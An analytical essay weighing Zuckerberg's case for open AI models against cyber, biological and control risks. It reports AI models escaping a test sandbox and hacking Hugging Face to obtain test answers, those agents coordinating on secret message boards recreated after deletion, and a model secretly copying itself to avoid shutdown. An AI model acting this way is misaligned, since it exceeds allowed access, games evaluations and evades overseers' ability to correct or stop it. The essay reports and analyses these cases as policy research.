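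OpenAI had caused the attack by accident. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped them when OpenAI made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

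Zuckerberg cites the case in his essay, saying that companies such as Hugging Face rely on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, not to patch anything, but the case still supports his argument. Hugging Face needed a capable model immediately, and this open model did the work that the closed ones refused. It was useful even though the attacker had stronger models, which suggests that a defender does not need the best AI for every task.

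The case gives much less support to his claim that institutions with more compute will keep small attackers in check. This attacker belonged to one of the largest AI companies and, by OpenAI's account, spent a substantial amount of inference compute just on reaching the internet. It was not the only such case. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

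Hugging Face also stopped the attack only after the models had obtained their target, the answers to a test. An attacker who wanted to destroy something would have had a weekend to do it. As an AI company, Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, but few hospitals or town councils do.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Another remedy is to vet defenders and give them versions that refuse fewer requests, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Vetting works for organisations that apply before they need access and get the right level of it. In a test described by The Hacker News, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks for users with its basic level of defensive access, and none for users cleared for practice attacks. Some of that blocking is deliberate, since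 the basic level does not cover practice attacks. An open model, however, is available to unvetted defenders and attackers alike.

The digital rights group Fight for the Future gives more weight to the defender. In a statement issued on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, argued that everyone needs capable open models because AI can now attack voting and benefits systems, and people have to be able to understand and counter those attacks (Fight for the Future, 2026). But he called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving and warned that "we will have lost" if everyone ends up using Meta's AI, even if it is fully open.

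Zuckerberg expects police, armies and large companies to protect people from criminals, whereas Lane wants people to be able to protect themselves, including from large companies. The Hugging Face case supports Lane's argument more directly than Zuckerberg's, since the company defended itself with a model it could download. But Lane does not weigh this benefit against how much the same models help attackers, and the people he most wants to protect often have nobody to run a model for them or install the fixes.

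### Giving the government unfinished models

To address the shortage of time, Zuckerberg proposes in the essay that AI companies lend engineers to the government and give it checkpoints of their new models, which are copies saved partway through training. The government could then find and fix flaws in critical systems before the finished models came out, without delaying their release.

This starts the work as early as possible, and the engineers would help with fixing, the slowest part of Project Glasswing so far. It would be especially valuable before an open release, because the developer cannot undo one.

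But an unfinished model may miss flaws that the finished one can find, particularly if models gain much of their skill at long tasks in the last stages of training. The government also does not run most of the banks, hospitals and power companies it would want to protect, so it could send them fixes but could not install them. Each extra copy of a model adds to the risk of theft. Zuckerberg does not say whether the government would have to report every flaw it found, and intelligence agencies might prefer to keep some secret for spying.

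The biggest weakness is that the weights would be released whether or not the flaws had been fixed. Suppose the government received a checkpoint three months before a model's weights came out. In the five months between May and November, the share of open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that had a known patch rose by only six percentage points. A government with plenty of engineers might do several times better and still leave most of the flaws unpatched on the day of release. The developer of a closed model could keep blocking hacking requests while the repairs continued, but nobody can do that once the weights are public.

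Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that society cannot learn from and correct, such as a catastrophic cyberattack. Zuckerberg worries about delays, but he does allow that taking more time to reduce new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead. Companies could address much of Newton's objection by withholding a model's weights until the most critical systems were patched, but Zuckerberg prefers close collaboration to what he calls a "rigid process and review timeline".

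## Whether stronger AI protects against biological attack, and whom it protects

A company can fix its own software overnight, but a government can't protect people from a new disease that quickly. It has to notice the outbreak, get a vaccine or treatment developed and tested, and then have it made and delivered, all while the infection spreads. Zuckerberg conceded to Patel in 2024 that his argument might not extend to biology. Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, thinks it fails there. He told TIME that July that a virus can kill within days, while getting a treatment to people can take years.

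### The race between an outbreak and a vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines were among the fastest ever developed. The times below are for Moderna's vaccine, which American regulators authorized on 18 December 2020.

| Stage | Time for Covid-19 | Could more AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the first known patients to the virus's published genome | About a month | Yes, if hospitals share the data |
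| Designing the vaccine | Two days | There is almost nothing left to save |
| Making a first batch and preparing for trials | Nine weeks | Partly |
| Human trials and authorization | Nine months | Partly, but volunteers still need time to develop immunity and meet the virus |
| Manufacture and delivery | At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any Covid-19 vaccine | Only a little, because this takes factories, freezers and nurses |

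Eleven months passed between the publication of the genome and the authorization. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, less than 1% of that time. Suppose infections double every five days and nothing slows them. A hundred cases would become 1.6 million in ten weeks. Ten weeks after the genome was published, Moderna had only just begun human trials. Miotti's estimate of "years" is too pessimistic for the first doses, but about right for many people in the poorest countries.

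Defenders have ways to save time. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so if someone released smallpox, the example Patel gave Zuckerberg, the government could start distributing doses without having to develop or make them first. Masks and isolation can slow many diseases before anyone has a vaccine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished. Large institutions can do all this because they have money, legal powers and time to prepare, so their advantage over a small attacker owes little to having stronger AI.

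An attacker, however, can choose a weapon that avoids these defences. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responds to the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones because there are more good people. He argues that the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, and that an attacker can pick the attack that is hardest to stop. His main example is biological weapons, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once. Bengio is writing about AIs that have turned against people, but human attackers can also choose their weapons.

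### How often an attacker has to succeed

Miotti also told TIME that offence "needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to be lucky every time. This is fair for a society that faces many attackers, but misleading about a single attacker, whose plan has many stages and can fail at any of them. Suppose an attack has five independent stages and a group has a 50% chance of getting through each one. The group has about a 3% chance of completing all five, but if a hundred such groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%.

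In the same example, if AI guaranteed success at two of the stages and didn't change the others, the group's overall chance would rise from about 3% to 12.5%. If the government then cut the chance of passing one of the other stages from 50% to 5%, the group's overall chance would fall to 1.25%, lower than before it had AI. The stages of a real attack are not independent, because a group that is good at one is probably good at others. Still, a defender can gain a lot by making a single stage very hard, and an attacker gains less from AI if it helps only with the easier stages.

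### What AI adds in tests and in the laboratory

AI already does better than most specialists on tests of biological knowledge. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

AI also helps novices with such questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that this one had 57 participants. But answering correctly on a computer doesn't show that someone could carry out the work.

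The largest trial in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the production of a virus. One group had the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

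This supports the view that an attack can fail at many points. More than half of each group managed to grow cells, one of the three core tasks, but only about one person in seventeen completed all three. The trial is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up.

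Poor advice was part of the reason the AI group did no better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models were often wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, an attacker can now download a better model than the participants had. Nobody has yet shown how many novices would finish with these newer models.

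Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, doubt that inexperience was ever much protection, and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives them some support, since far more novices grew cells than its designers had expected, but the later tasks proved harder than expected. People with some training may be the greater concern. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that they could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it did not test this.

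There is less evidence on open-weight models, and much of it comes from their developers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, while 31% was enough to beat the median expert. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that developed the test, had found in April that an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. The two sets of questions may have differed slightly, but the best open models seem close to a leading closed one on this kind of knowledge. Zuckerberg's premise that everyone has similar models therefore holds fairly well here, for attackers as well as defenders.

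Reflection AI also asked 20 people without a scientific education to spend five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used China's Kimi K3 scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no comparison group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. With so few people, this could reflect the person more than the model. But the highest score matters more than the typical one if an attack takes only one capable person.

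The same report tested how often models refuse biological requests they should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused the most, at 77%, followed by Beam at 65%. Ten of the 13 models refused 36% or less. Muse Glimmer's result is to Meta's credit, although someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

### Zuckerberg's answers in 2026

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but this has rarely become a serious problem. He suggests that such attacks, unlike hacking, may offer little chance to make money. Bengio's explanation is that a disease can come back to harm whoever released it. Neither reason would deter the few people who want mass death and don't care about profit or survival. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s,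 but it failed because it lacked ability. AI might give a similar group some of that ability.

A lack of attacks is also poor evidence of how many people are doing worrying work. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for risky biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research is far from an attack. Anthropic could find and block these conversations only because Claude is a closed model.

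Zuckerberg's best proposal is to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, because he expects physical things to be easier to control than knowledge. In their review, Chan and colleagues largely agree. They find that AI helps mainly with digital work, and they call DNA synthesis, which turns a digital design into physical material, a critical control point. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order, which could make one stage of an attack much harder for everyone, whichever model they had downloaded. But Chan and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted design makes such checks harder, and that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines.

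His other proposal is to develop cures faster, partly by streamlining how regulators test and approve treatments. This addresses the longest stage before a vaccine is authorized and would be useful even without an attack, but it would not help much with manufacturing and delivery.

Police might also use AI to uncover an attack while someone is still preparing it. This is probably where Zuckerberg's argument works best in biology, because more compute helps with searching through large amounts of information. He wants AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems. He also wants personal agents to have a fully private mode, in which even Meta couldn't see what people were doing. He has good reasons for that, but it would make this kind of policing harder.

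Finally, Zuckerberg says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, though he doesn't say what would count as one. This approach is sensible when the early harms are small, but Newton's objection about harms that society cannot learn from applies here too. Newton's other example in Platformer is an engineered pandemic. Open release makes the problem worse, because a new strategy could prevent future releases but couldn't recall models that are already out. Zuckerberg could partly answer Newton by acting on earlier signs, such as a failed attack or a trial in which AI helped many more novices succeed in the laboratory.

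### Whom the large institutions protect

Zuckerberg's argument treats large institutions as defenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, told TIME in 2024 that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power and commit injustices.

Zuckerberg's argument works equally well for a dictatorship, which is a serious problem for him. If more compute helps the police check criminals, a secret police can use it to check dissidents. In his 2026 essay, he recognizes the danger of tyranny and argues that AI should primarily empower individuals, with strong privacy. But if the side with more compute usually wins, giving citizens the same models as their government won't protect them. Keeping models closed wouldn't solve this either, since a powerful state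 can build its own or steal one. It would hinder poorer authoritarian states more, since they might otherwise download models they couldn't build.

Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered hacking and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with new institutions and few resources. Zuckerberg's argument depends on there being an institution capable of checking misuse. An attacker can use a downloaded model against any country, but a country without skilled staff or much compute is much less able to use the same model to defend itself. The slow delivery of Covid-19 vaccines to poor countries suggests that they can't count on richer ones to protect them in time.

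Still, these countries may need open models more than anyone. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio warned that a couple of countries and a few companies might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. He counted shared power as a benefit of open weights, though he thought it impossible to keep such models from bad actors. A poor country might therefore be in danger whether the best models are open or closed, and it has little say in which they will be.

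### Whether AI stays under its users' control

Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that the defenders' AI does what they want. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called for a pause on advanced AI development. Newton similarly objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has power, when the more basic question is whether people can control the systems at all. Bengio adds that an AI may behave badly even if its owner has good intentions. If so, AIs may not help the defenders even when most owners mean well.

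Zuckerberg argues that no single AI should be in a position to take over. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that serve their different goals, so that the agents compete and check one another. He also wants several leading laboratories to build models with different values. He says people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinize agents, developers must have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals.

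Popularity is weak evidence of that. People can see whether an agent books the right flight, but they rarely see how it behaves when its instructions conflict with its goal. Reflection AI tested Beam in 16 situations that gave it a chance to escape control. Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight. But in one situation, when it learned that its operators would permanently shut it down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling them. Its reasoning was about finishing the job, and it usually acknowledged beforehand that such copying was against the rules.

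Agents may also cooperate when people expect them to check one another. Ella Markianos reported in Platformer that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack coordinated their escape on secret message boards, which they set up again after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents came from one company and shared a task, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how agents with rival owners would behave. But if most people get their agents from a handful of developers, millions of agents with different owners may still have the same faults. Open weights could reduce that risk a little, because people can retrain a model to behave differently.
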